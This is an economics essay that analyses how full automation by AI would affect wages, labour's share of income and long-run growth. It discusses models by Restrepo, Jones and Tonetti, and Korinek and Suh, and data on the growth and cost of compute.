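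That estimate implies that one H100 does the work of about 15 people. If this held for every task, labour's share would fall to 50 percent with 34 times the end-2025 stock of compute and to 1 percent with 3,400 times. The amount of compute needed is probably higher, because a worker's compute-equivalent depends on whichever task they can do that requires the most compute, not on the tasks GPT-5 could do.

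Memory can also be the limiting resource. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate by Jason Li that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, or billions if they use efficient open models. If each agent did as much work as one person, the frontier agents would do at most 1/46 as much work as people, but the efficient agents might do about as much as people.

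H also shrinks when tasks need less compute. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Chips have become only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so most of this fall probably comes from better models and software. If every task needed a tenth of the compute, labour's share would fall to 1 percent with a tenth of the chips.

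### The zone without AGI

Wages don't have to fall when labor's share of income does. In Proposition 6, Restrepo states that total wages at every date during and after the transition are at least as high as they were before AGI.

He argues this by imagining that two of the 100 people in the phone economy move to a zone without machines, where they work exactly as people did before. The original economy made 50 phones an hour with 100 people, so under constant returns these two make one phone an hour. If the wage outside the zone had fallen to 0.4 phones an hour, their departure would reduce output in the rest of the economy by only about 0.8 phones an hour, and total output would rise. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the wage must be at least half a phone an hour.

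If workers have different skills, the zone must include the same small fraction of every group, because reproducing the old economy requires all of them. The argument therefore applies only to workers' total earnings, and some groups can still lose, as the designers and assemblers did in the three-task economy.

Thompson and colleagues cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation mostly takes over workers' most expert tasks. One likely reason is that more people can do the tasks that remain. In Restrepo's model, people with different skills can't do each other's tasks, so the model leaves out this effect.

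### Compared with what?

The baseline for Proposition 6 is an economy with no compute, in which people do every task. Task models also treat ordinary machinery as automation, so on a strict reading this economy has no machines. Today's wages are far above what people could earn in such an economy, so they could fall a long way without contradicting the proposition. Thompson and colleagues object on these grounds that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

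Wages might not fall that far. In the phone economy, total wages fell from 500 phones an hour to 158 when the method for automating assembly arrived late, but this was still more than the 50 phones people made without machines. In Korinek and Suh's example with fixed capital, wages do fall to the minimum the proposition allows, because machines need the same amount of capital for every task.

Workers couldn't protect today's wages by setting up a zone with today's technology, because they would also need today's machines. In the late-arrival example, a zone with 1 percent of the workers would need 1 percent of the 10,000 units of compute. Restrepo's reasoning then implies that the sum of wages and income from the compute that already existed can't fall below today's level. This sum rises from 1,000 phones to 1,739, but all of the gain goes to the owners of compute.

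### Land, energy and tools

A zone without AGI also needs land. If land is scarce, people in the zone have to compete for it with a much richer automated economy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument then fails. Trammell likewise concludes that if machines are perfect substitutes for people and returns to scale are decreasing, abundant machines push wages down because each worker has fewer natural resources to work with.

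How fast wages fall depends on how important land is. In the earlier case, where land receives 5 percent of income and σ = 1, each tenfold increase in the pool of compute and labour lowers wages by 11 percent, and a millionfold increase halves them. If σ were below 1, land's share of income would grow and wages would fall much faster. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near present conditions because natural resources now receive only a small share of income.

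Restrepo replies first that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. Second, even if it didn't, total income from everything except compute would still rise, because the zone could take its share of the land with it. He adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." In the example with land, the millionfold increase that halves wages also raises landowners' income about 500,000-fold, so the total rises. But that gain goes only to people who own land, and many people have only their labour to sell.

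Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. It gives about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, and two in three within 100, with land and energy as the main long-run limits. The example with a 5 percent share for land suggests a slower decline. But Epoch AI's 20-year estimate also relies on the possibility that AI workers may multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they need, which would lower the value of everyone's work.

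Wages can also fall when nothing is in fixed supply, because capital moves to more profitable uses. Trammell gives an example in which some production needs only capital and the rest needs both workers and equipment. Suppose workers' output is the square root of the product of workers and equipment, and automated factories make 0.25 units of output per unit of capital. Owners then give each worker four units of equipment, because at that level equipment earns the same return as the factories, and the wage is 1. If the factories become ten times as productive, owners leave only 0.04 units of equipment with each worker, and the wage drops to 0.1.

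Proposition 6 still holds in this example only because people with no equipment produce nothing, so the floor under wages is zero. Workers would do better in a zone that kept its equipment, but the owners would earn more by moving it to the factories. If the equipment people use improved as fast as the automated factories, wages would rise instead.

### Who receives the income from compute

In Restrepo's model, all income that doesn't go to labour goes to the owners of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

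OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most advanced AI models but own very little of the hardware they use, renting the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This matters because Restrepo's model treats the methods for automating tasks as free for everyone to use. If a few companies controlled the best methods, they could keep part of the income that the model assigns to compute.

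Restrepo suggests sharing this income through a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing what it earns. With 100,000 units of compute, workers in the phone economy earn a total of 158 phones an hour, and the owners of compute earn 15,811. A 10 percent tax on compute income would raise 1,581 phones an hour, ten times total wages. The tax wouldn't reduce output in the model, because the growth of compute doesn't depend on what its owners earn, but in reality it might discourage investment.

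Trammell expects that most people's income will eventually come from investments or redistribution, whatever happens to wages. He thinks full automation could even reduce inequality, because governments now limit taxes on productive people partly to avoid discouraging them from working, and a tax wouldn't make robots work less.

Thompson and colleagues worry that owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which would affect redistribution and whether workers still received their marginal product. Restrepo's chapter suggests one reason for this concern. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." In the phone economy with 100,000 units of compute, a strike by every worker would reduce output by only 1 percent.

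## If some task can never be automated

Workers become dispensable in Restrepo's model because every task has a finite compute requirement. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and the first has an infinite requirement, so only people can ever do it. A hundred people do 100 units of the first task, and machines do the second, using one unit of compute per unit of work. The table shows output when compute reaches a million units, and compares it with an economy in which machines can do both tasks at that rate.

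| σ | Output if only people can do one task | Output if machines can do both | Workers' share of income if only people can do one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Just under 100 | About 250,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 10,000 | About 500,000 | 50% |
| 2 | About 1.02 million | About 2 million | 1% |

The task that can't be automated cuts output about 2,500-fold when σ is ½, 50-fold when σ is 1, and only by half when σ is 2. If compute keeps growing by 40 percent a year, output growth falls toward zero when σ is ½, stays at 18 percent when σ is 1, and is close to 40 percent when σ is 2.

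Under full automation, σ doesn't affect long-run growth because the economy can use new compute to expand both tasks in the same proportion, without substituting one for the other. When one task stays at 100 units, new compute can expand only the other, and σ determines how much that raises output.

The weight of the human task also matters. With σ = 1, lowering that weight from a half to 5 percent would raise growth from 18 percent to 38 percent. With σ below 1, a smaller weight raises the ceiling on output but doesn't remove it. For example, if σ is ½ and the human task receives 1 percent of income today, output can never exceed 100 times its present level.

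People gain from being able to do a task that machines can't. With σ = ½, each of the hundred workers would earn 0.25 units of output in an economy without machines, almost 1 if machines did only the other task, and 0.25 again if machines could do both. But full automation would make the economy so much richer that a 0.03 percent tax on compute income could replace the wages they lost.

### Growth in the slowest task

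Aghion and colleagues concluded that if tasks are complements, long-run growth depends on the essential tasks that improve most slowly, however fast the others improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

Output growth is an average of the growth rates of all tasks, weighted by their shares of income. When σ is below 1, the price of a fast-growing task falls by more than its quantity rises, so its share shrinks and the average moves towards the growth rates of the slow tasks. If σ is ½, and machine and human work start at equal amounts but machine work grows by 40 percent a year and human work by 0.5 percent, output grows by 17 percent in the first year, 1.5 percent in the eleventh and 0.54 percent in the twenty-first.

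In the model of Aghion and colleagues, people and machines don't get better at a given task, and the pace of automation is fixed in advance. Jones and Tonetti let people and machines improve at different rates in every task, with firms using whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also use US data to estimate how much of past growth came from automation.

### Automation since 1950

Economists measure productivity growth as the part of output growth that more capital and labour can't explain. In the US private business sector it averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split it into two parts:

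productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at given tasks, plus the rate of any improvement that affects all tasks. The machines' advantage is how much faster they improve than people do.

The baseline calculation starts from the standard accounts, in which labour becomes 2.3 percent more effective each year. Part of that gain came from machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, this makes labour 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent, more effective each year. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. To explain total growth, the machines' advantage must then be about 3.6 percentage points a year, since −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.2.

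The baseline can be near zero even though workers today produce far more than workers in 1950, because it leaves out help from machines and the accounts already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that college graduates are probably not much better than they used to be at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

This explains why 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, and the machines' advantage would have applied to a vanishing part of the economy. The estimate assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with so few uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti admit may not be true.

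### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No official statistics record which tasks machines do. For each industry, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks that the industry already needed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to estimate, at ten-year intervals, what fraction of each task machines did, and averaged the answers with equal weights. For private business as a whole, the automated share rises from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In recent years it is about 50 percent in retail and more than 85 percent in the computer industry.

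The 87 percent figure depends heavily on these answers. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation contributed much. The result also varies with σ. Freezing automation would have removed at least 57 percent of productivity growth if σ is 0.1 and at least 134 percent if σ is 0.5. In the second case, productivity would have fallen.

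In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT measure the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but consistent answers could still be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that takes people a long time, such as complex calculation, is often easy for machines.

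### How much depends on σ

Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's evidence comes from computers' falling share of income, and it ends before AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Their March 2026 draft sets σ at 0.3, and a later draft, discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), sets it at 0.2.

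Even the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 is important. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now receive a share s of income, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Jones and Tonetti show that output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to software, which is about 2 percent of US output, and to two larger groups of tasks.

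| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain if s is one third | Gain if s is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti put the income share of all cognitive work at roughly one third, assuming that labour receives two thirds of income and half of this pays for cognitive tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from an essay by Jones in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In that calculation, AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. This matches the formula with σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, the same change would double output.

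These gains don't count any work the replaced workers do next. If the cognitive workers in the one-third case all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. The true figure is probably between the two, because workers need time to retrain, as an accountant would to become an electrician.

### Two forecasts

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of output on new ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people. Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at a given task by only 0.5 percent a year. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

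The two scenarios differ in how fast machines improve. In the slow one, machines keep the advantage they have had across private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the fast one, machines have the computer industry's advantage of 9.5 percentage points a year, and growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, almost two decades before income becomes infinite. The fast scenario begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, already twice the actual trend, so it describes a world where such automation started some years ago.

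Jones presented newer simulations in May 2026 in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The slow scenario barely changes, but growth in the fast one reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti run each scenario three ways: machines eventually do every task, the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or about 3 percent of tasks stay with people permanently. In the slow scenario, all three give almost the same path for 75 years. In the fast scenario, the permanent human tasks prevent the explosion, and growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

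The ceiling has so little effect in the slow scenario because it is far away. Suppose people end up doing 5 percent of tasks, down from 19 percent in 2023, and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. With σ = 0.3, the ceiling on output per worker is about 8.5 times its 2023 level under the Jones and Tonetti formulas, if people themselves do not improve. At 2 percent annual growth, output per worker would take over a century to reach that level. The ceiling is about 6 times the 2023 level if σ is 0.2 and 25 times if it is 0.5.

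The more immediate question is how quickly machines take over the tasks they can eventually do. In the middle run, whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

(people's annual improvement + annual automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth explodes if this number is above 1. In the slow scenario it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or 0.98. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent, it is about 2. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the number in the slow scenario would be 1.3. A small error in σ or in ChatGPT's estimates could therefore move the slow scenario above 1, although an explosion would still take a long time. In the January draft, the equivalent scenario was above 1.

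### Objections to the forecasts

The best evidence for slow change is that US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and computers arrived (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Jones thinks AI could still speed up growth, but only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. The historical record may be a poor guide if AI can learn almost any task.

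Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the January draft contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, but in practice companies would have strong incentives to work on whichever task was holding back the rest. I think this is the most serious objection. The value of fixing a weak link rises as the rest of the economy grows, so the last human tasks should attract far more research than they have in the past. But if machines can't do a task, this research can only make people better at it.

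Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that companies can multiply through investment. Jones and Tonetti could already count such workers as capital, so the disagreement is about how soon capital will be able to do the remaining tasks. Coey also points out that people often work with AI on a single task, while the model assumes that one replaces the other. If better machines also made people much better at the hard-to-automate tasks, growth could continue without full automation, and the assumed improvement of 0.5 percent a year would be too low.

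Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because of a forecast that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is correct unless one of the remaining weak links is something compute can't expand, such as land, energy or minerals. In that case, σ matters just as much as it does for a human task.

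### Physical work

Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people may keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. Most of these involve physical work, which is Bara's candidate for a task that machines can never fully take over.

Restrepo already allows compute requirements to differ between tasks, so Bara changes the long-run result only by assuming that some physical tasks require infinite compute. With σ = 1, labour's share of income then settles at the weight of physical work in production instead of falling to zero. Output grows at an average of the growth rates of compute and effective labour, so better tools for workers can permanently add to growth.

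Bara's numerical example instead uses the finite gap described earlier, with physical work taking ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. The two kinds of work have equal weights, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over all cognitive work by year 11.5 but don't start physical work until year 92. Bara puts labour's share at zero by year 100, which is too early, because machines have only just begun to add to what people do. By Restrepo's formula, workers still receive 17 percent of income in year 100, and their share falls to 1 percent around year 115.

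The dates are also very sensitive to how fast compute grows. If compute tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, machines would start physical work after about 17 years. But the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers. With a thousand times as many workers, and compute growing at Bara's rate, both original dates would come about 35 years later.

Bara justifies the infinite requirement by pointing to physical limits such as energy and the need for robots to react in real time. This seems unconvincing because human bodies do the same work in real time with modest energy. Robots may remain expensive or clumsy for a long time, but that implies a high requirement rather than an infinite one. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a well-known robot race in 2005. This shows how slow physical automation can be, but it isn't an example of a task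 that machines can't do.

Poor test results are weak evidence of impossibility for the same reason. Thompson and colleagues argued that some tasks may need enormous amounts of compute, citing the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a system can work out and apply rules it has not seen before. That score was 16 percent in August 2025, compared with an average of 62 percent for people, and it is now far too old to describe what AI can do.

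A lack of data could also keep a task from being automated. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, machines improve through data, and automation stays partial forever under some conditions.

### Checking what machines produce

Another task that might never be automated is the human checking that Catalini and colleagues expect to limit growth. Its cost depends on people's time and on how long mistakes take to show up. That would explain why the first popular AI products made short texts, images and small pieces of code. A person can check these in seconds, but checking a year-long engineering project is much harder.

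In the two-task economy, humans do the checking, and σ is close to zero because more unchecked work can't make up for missing checks. If each of 100 checkers can approve 1,000 units of machine work, useful output can't exceed 100,000 units, no matter how much compute there is. Tools that let each checker approve more work would raise this limit in proportion.

The number of good checkers could also fall. Catalini and colleagues argue that people learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which companies automate first. Experts also help train their replacements when they turn their experience into data. If the number of checkers in the example fell by half, useful output would too, even if compute kept growing. Companies might respond by using unchecked work, which Catalini and colleagues expect to be profitable for each company but to create hidden risks for everyone else.

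All this makes checking a plausible weak link during the transition, but a less plausible permanent one. Computers can already check formal mathematical proofs without human help. A human expert reviewing a bridge design uses a finite brain and limited information, which suggests that a machine could do the same work. Some checks take years because the consequences take years to appear, but that delay affects people as much as machines. A machine can't supply a person who accepts responsibility for the result. Catalini and colleagues include this in the work they expect to remain valuable, but accepting responsibility is a different task from finding mistakes.

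### Work that people value because a person does it

Sport is the strongest candidate for a task with an infinite compute requirement, because people want to watch a human do it. But it is unlikely to be a weak link, since nothing suggests that a shortage of athletes could limit the production of food, houses and medicine. If σ between sport and everything else is above 1, the economy can grow almost as fast as compute while athletes become steadily better paid.

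Thompson and colleagues also suggest that people whose basic needs are met may want to work for its own sake, to be creative or to keep learning. Full automation could then make them worse off even as output rose. This is a serious welfare concern, but it doesn't limit production, because machines can do the same kind of work alongside people who enjoy it.

To stop growth permanently, a task needs both an infinite compute requirement and a σ below 1. Physical work and checking probably have a σ below 1 but finite compute requirements. Sport has an infinite requirement, but its σ is probably not below 1. A task is most likely to meet both conditions because of a rule. If the law required a human official to approve every new factory or medicine, no machine could do that task, and no amount of other work could replace it. The limit would last only as long as people kept the rule, and the pressure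 to drop it would be intense. In the two-task economy with σ = ½, a hundred officials would hold output just under 100, while dropping the rule would raise it to 250,000.

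## What limits the growth of compute

In the long run, output in Restrepo's model grows at the same rate as compute. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so the model can't predict whether the economy will grow by 2 percent a year or 200. The growth rate depends on what compute costs, what share of output people spend on it, and whether the supply of energy and materials it needs can grow too. For this reason, Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain the supply of compute.

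### Paying for compute out of output

Suppose people spend a share s of output on new compute. Each unit of compute costs p units of output, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out every year. The economy then buys sY/p units a year and loses δQ. Replacing Y with A(Q + H), the output of a fully automated economy, and dividing by Q gives the growth rate of compute:

g_Q = (sA/p)·(1 + H/Q) − δ

As compute grows, H/Q shrinks towards zero, and the growth rate approaches:

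g_Q = sA/p − δ

This is the growth rate of an AK model, with a price for compute added.

In an example economy, a unit of compute produces as much in a year as it costs, so A/p is 1. People spend 30 percent of output on compute, and 20 percent of the stock wears out each year. Compute grows by 40 percent a year when Q equals H, because the output that people produce also pays for compute. Growth falls to 20 percent when Q is three times H and approaches 10 percent in the long run.

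Unlike in Restrepo's model, doubling A now raises long-run growth, in this example from 10 percent to 40 percent. Halving the price of compute has the same effect.

Growth can also stop if people spend too little of output on compute. At 15 percent, sA/p would be less than δ, so the share of compute's own output spent on new compute would not replace what wears out. Output from human labour would let compute grow at first, but compute would stop growing at three times H, assuming that this is enough for machines to work on every task. This is one way compute could stay bounded, as Thompson and colleagues warn. Restrepo's second premise then fails, even though machines can do everything in this economy.

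### When the price of compute falls

If the price of compute falls steadily, sA/p rises every year, and so does the growth rate. The table continues the example with a 30 percent spending share and leaves out the contribution of human labour. The two faster columns use measured rates of improvement. Thompson and colleagues report 8 percent a year for ordinary microprocessors between 2008 and 2013, and Epoch AI estimates 49 percent a year for AI chips since 2023.

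| Year | Growth of compute if its price is constant | If a dollar buys 8% more each year | If a dollar buys 49% more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 47% |
| 5 | 10% | 24% | 200% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 1,600% |

Compute stays finite at every date, but its growth rate keeps rising as long as its price keeps falling. If the price settles at a minimum, growth settles at a constant rate. Temporary progress in chip-making therefore makes growth permanently faster, whereas in Restrepo's model temporary progress in algorithms only makes output permanently higher.

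The last column is not a forecast, for two reasons. The first is that falling prices discourage buying. Suppose 100 dollars' worth of compute earns 50 dollars a year. If the price of compute stays constant, the owner ends the year with 50 dollars of income and 80 dollars' worth of working machines, a return of 30 percent. If new compute becomes 33 percent cheaper over the year, as it does when a dollar buys 49 percent more, the remaining machines are worth only about 54 dollars. The return drops to 4 percent, and many buyers would rather wait.

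The other reason is that chips are only part of the cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers account for 60 percent of its total cost of ownership. If servers became free and everything else cost the same, a dollar would buy only 2.5 times as much compute. In the example, growth would rise from 10 percent to 55 percent and stay there. A dollar could buy more compute than that if new chips also did more work per watt, because each computation would then need less of the building and its power supply. But Restrepo's Q also includes the machinery that does physical work, and bricklaying robots may not get cheaper as quickly as chips.

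### How fast compute is growing

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and its growth has since slowed a little. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

Growth in new sales has slowed similarly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds that the signs of this are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

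These rates depend on how one measures compute. The 2.6-fold figure counts eight-bit operations. Running AI agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Under a measure that includes these, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year.

The amount of compute sold can grow because people spend more or because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 39 billion dollars of spending on AI chips in 2023, 120 billion in 2024 and 196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. In 2024, spending tripled while performance per dollar rose by 23 percent. In 2025, spending rose by 63 percent and performance per dollar by 91 percent.

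Spending on AI chips can't keep growing at its recent pace. The chips cost less than 0.2 percent of world output in 2025, but if spending on them kept growing by 63 percent a year while world output grew by 3 percent, it would pass a tenth of world output in about nine years. Once spending stops rising as a share of output, purchases of compute can grow only through growth in output and in the compute a dollar buys. With output growing by 3 percent a year, purchases could grow by 53 percent a year if a dollar bought 49 percent more compute each year, but by only 11 percent if it bought 8 percent more.

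Spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The large cloud companies are closer to a limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building, which they will do only if they expect AI to earn the money back.

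### Is hardware progress slowing?

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper so quickly. They show that microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003, 23 percent between 2003 and 2011, 12 percent between 2011 and 2015, and 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. Growth in performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent a year to 29 percent and then 8 percent. They expect AI chips to run into the same physical limits, because the smallest features on a chip are approaching the size of atoms.

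Those series end in 2018 and 2013, and they cover general-purpose processors rather than AI chips. The newer evidence shows no such slowdown. Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers involved, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement. Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much and does about 200 times as much work. That is about 37 times as much work per dollar, which over nine years is again growth of about 49 percent a year.

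Thompson and colleagues report that more efficient hardware multiplied the compute available for training language models by 45 between 2014 and 2023, an increase of about 53 percent a year. Better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by 22,000, or roughly tripling it every year.

Still, twelve quarters of data is a small sample, especially because progress came in bursts. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI also uses peak specifications, which real workloads rarely reach. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that compute has already stopped getting cheaper, but it is a weak basis for forecasts of the 2040s.

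The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Thompson co-wrote, finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Better algorithms account for most of this fall, and they raise A in the growth formula just as cheaper chips do. But A depends on every task, including those AI still does badly, and these price estimates cover only levels of performance AI has already reached. In the earlier economy with 100 tasks and σ = ½, cutting the compute needed for the 99 easy tasks to zero would raise A only about fourfold. In the example with a 30 percent spending share, that would still be enough to raise growth from 10 percent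 to 100 percent. So when people buy compute out of output, progress can speed up growth a great deal even if it leaves the hardest task untouched.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Chips need factories, which need buildings, tools, chemicals and electricity, and the companies that supply these have suppliers of their own. As compute becomes a large part of the economy, it can't grow much faster than this whole system unless technology keeps improving.

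Epoch AI's Venkat Somala finds that a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, held back AI chip production in late 2024, and that a shortage of memory did so through 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production. Companies can build more packaging plants and memory factories, so these shortages delay growth rather than end it. Korinek and Suh similarly say that chips and chip factories are likely to be scarce in the short term but that people can produce more of both, while some of the minerals in the chips are truly limited.

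Korinek and Suh's figures for a fully automated economy also give a simple estimate of its maximum growth rate. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and loses a tenth of a unit to wear. Even if people consumed nothing, the economy could grow by at most 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years.

A more detailed calculation uses US government input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and assumes that robots and data centres replace all workers. It gives a fastest possible doubling time of roughly 9 to 14 months if people reinvest all output, and about 1.2 to 2.2 years if they consume a plausible share. The calculation accounts for construction delays and poorer ores, but it also assumes that factories run far longer hours than today and that robots costing about 30,000 dollars each can do all physical work. It leaves out further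 improvements in technology, which would make growth faster.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is already doubling every nine months, as fast as the whole economy would double in the most optimistic of these estimates. This is possible because the chip industry is still small enough to draw materials, engineers and electricity from the rest of the economy, and because each new generation of chips provides more computing power for the same money. An economy made up mostly of data centres, robots and their suppliers could not draw resources from a larger one.

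### Adding a fixed input

So far, the economy could produce more of everything it needed. Now suppose that it also needs a fixed input, such as land, which receives a share 1 − a of income and combines with everything else at σ = 1. Output is then:

Y = B(Q + H)^a

Here *B* is a constant that includes the amount of land. If the growth rate of compute is taken as given, the fixed amount of land slows output growth only slightly, as in the earlier example with a 5 percent share for land, because output still grows at *a* times the rate of compute growth.

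The result is very different when people have to buy compute out of output. Leaving out human labour, compute grows at the rate:

g_Q = sB/(p·Q^(1−a)) − δ

As Q grows, the first term shrinks because each unit of compute has less land and so produces less. Growth stops once the whole compute budget is spent on replacing what wears out. The next table starts from the same 10 percent growth rate as before, with 20 percent of compute wearing out each year.

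| Income share of the fixed input | Years until the growth of compute halves | Compute when growth stops, relative to the start | Output when growth stops, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 255 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5% | 51 | 3,300 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 26 | 58 | 38 |
| 20% | 13 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

A finite limit can thus be so remote that it hardly matters, or close enough to end growth within a few generations. The level of the limit also depends on how productive compute is at the start. If the fixed input has a 10 percent share, compute stops growing at 58 times its initial level when its initial growth rate is 10 percent a year, but at about ten million times when that rate is 80 percent.

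Better technology can keep growth from stopping. With a 10 percent share for land, each 1 percent fall in the price of compute raises the stock that the economy can maintain by about 10 percent. If the price fell by 1 percent a year forever, compute would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year and output by 9 percent. Growth stops only if both the fixed input and the technology stay the same. New ideas that raise the productivity of the whole economy would help in the same way.

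### Korinek and Suh's fixed input

Korinek and Suh find a similar limit when households decide for themselves how much to save. They call the fixed input M, for minerals or matter, and it can also stand for land, space or sunlight. Once labour is no longer scarce, an extra unit of capital produces less the more capital there already is. Households stop adding to their savings when the return only just covers depreciation, δ, and the reward that they require for waiting, ρ. This happens when the capital stock reaches a level K*, which solves:

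a·A·(K* + L)^(a−1)·M^(1−a) = ρ + δ

In this model a worker can do the same work as one unit of capital, so ρ + δ is also the wage. If capital loses 10 percent of its value a year (δ) and savers require a 4 percent return (ρ), workers end up earning 0.14 units of output a year. In the version without a fixed input, they earn 0.5 after full automation. The wage still ends up at 0.14 if the fixed input's share is small, because households accumulate more capital until the return falls to the same level.

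The fixed input, M, also changes the outcome when people always keep some tasks. Korinek and Suh rerun their business-as-usual scenario with M receiving 10 percent of income. Wages, which rise forever in the original scenario, now peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

Labour stays scarce only while there is enough capital to do all the work that machines can do. Capital can keep up with automation unless some input is fixed. A fixed input caps capital at K*, while the share of tasks that machines can do keeps rising towards 100 percent. If K* were 20 times the amount of labour, for example, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do about 95 percent of tasks.

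Because capital stops growing in this economy, though, workers' share of income settles above zero, at aL/(K* + L), or about 4 percent if K* is 20 times L. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, workers' share of income falls to zero but their wages hold steady.

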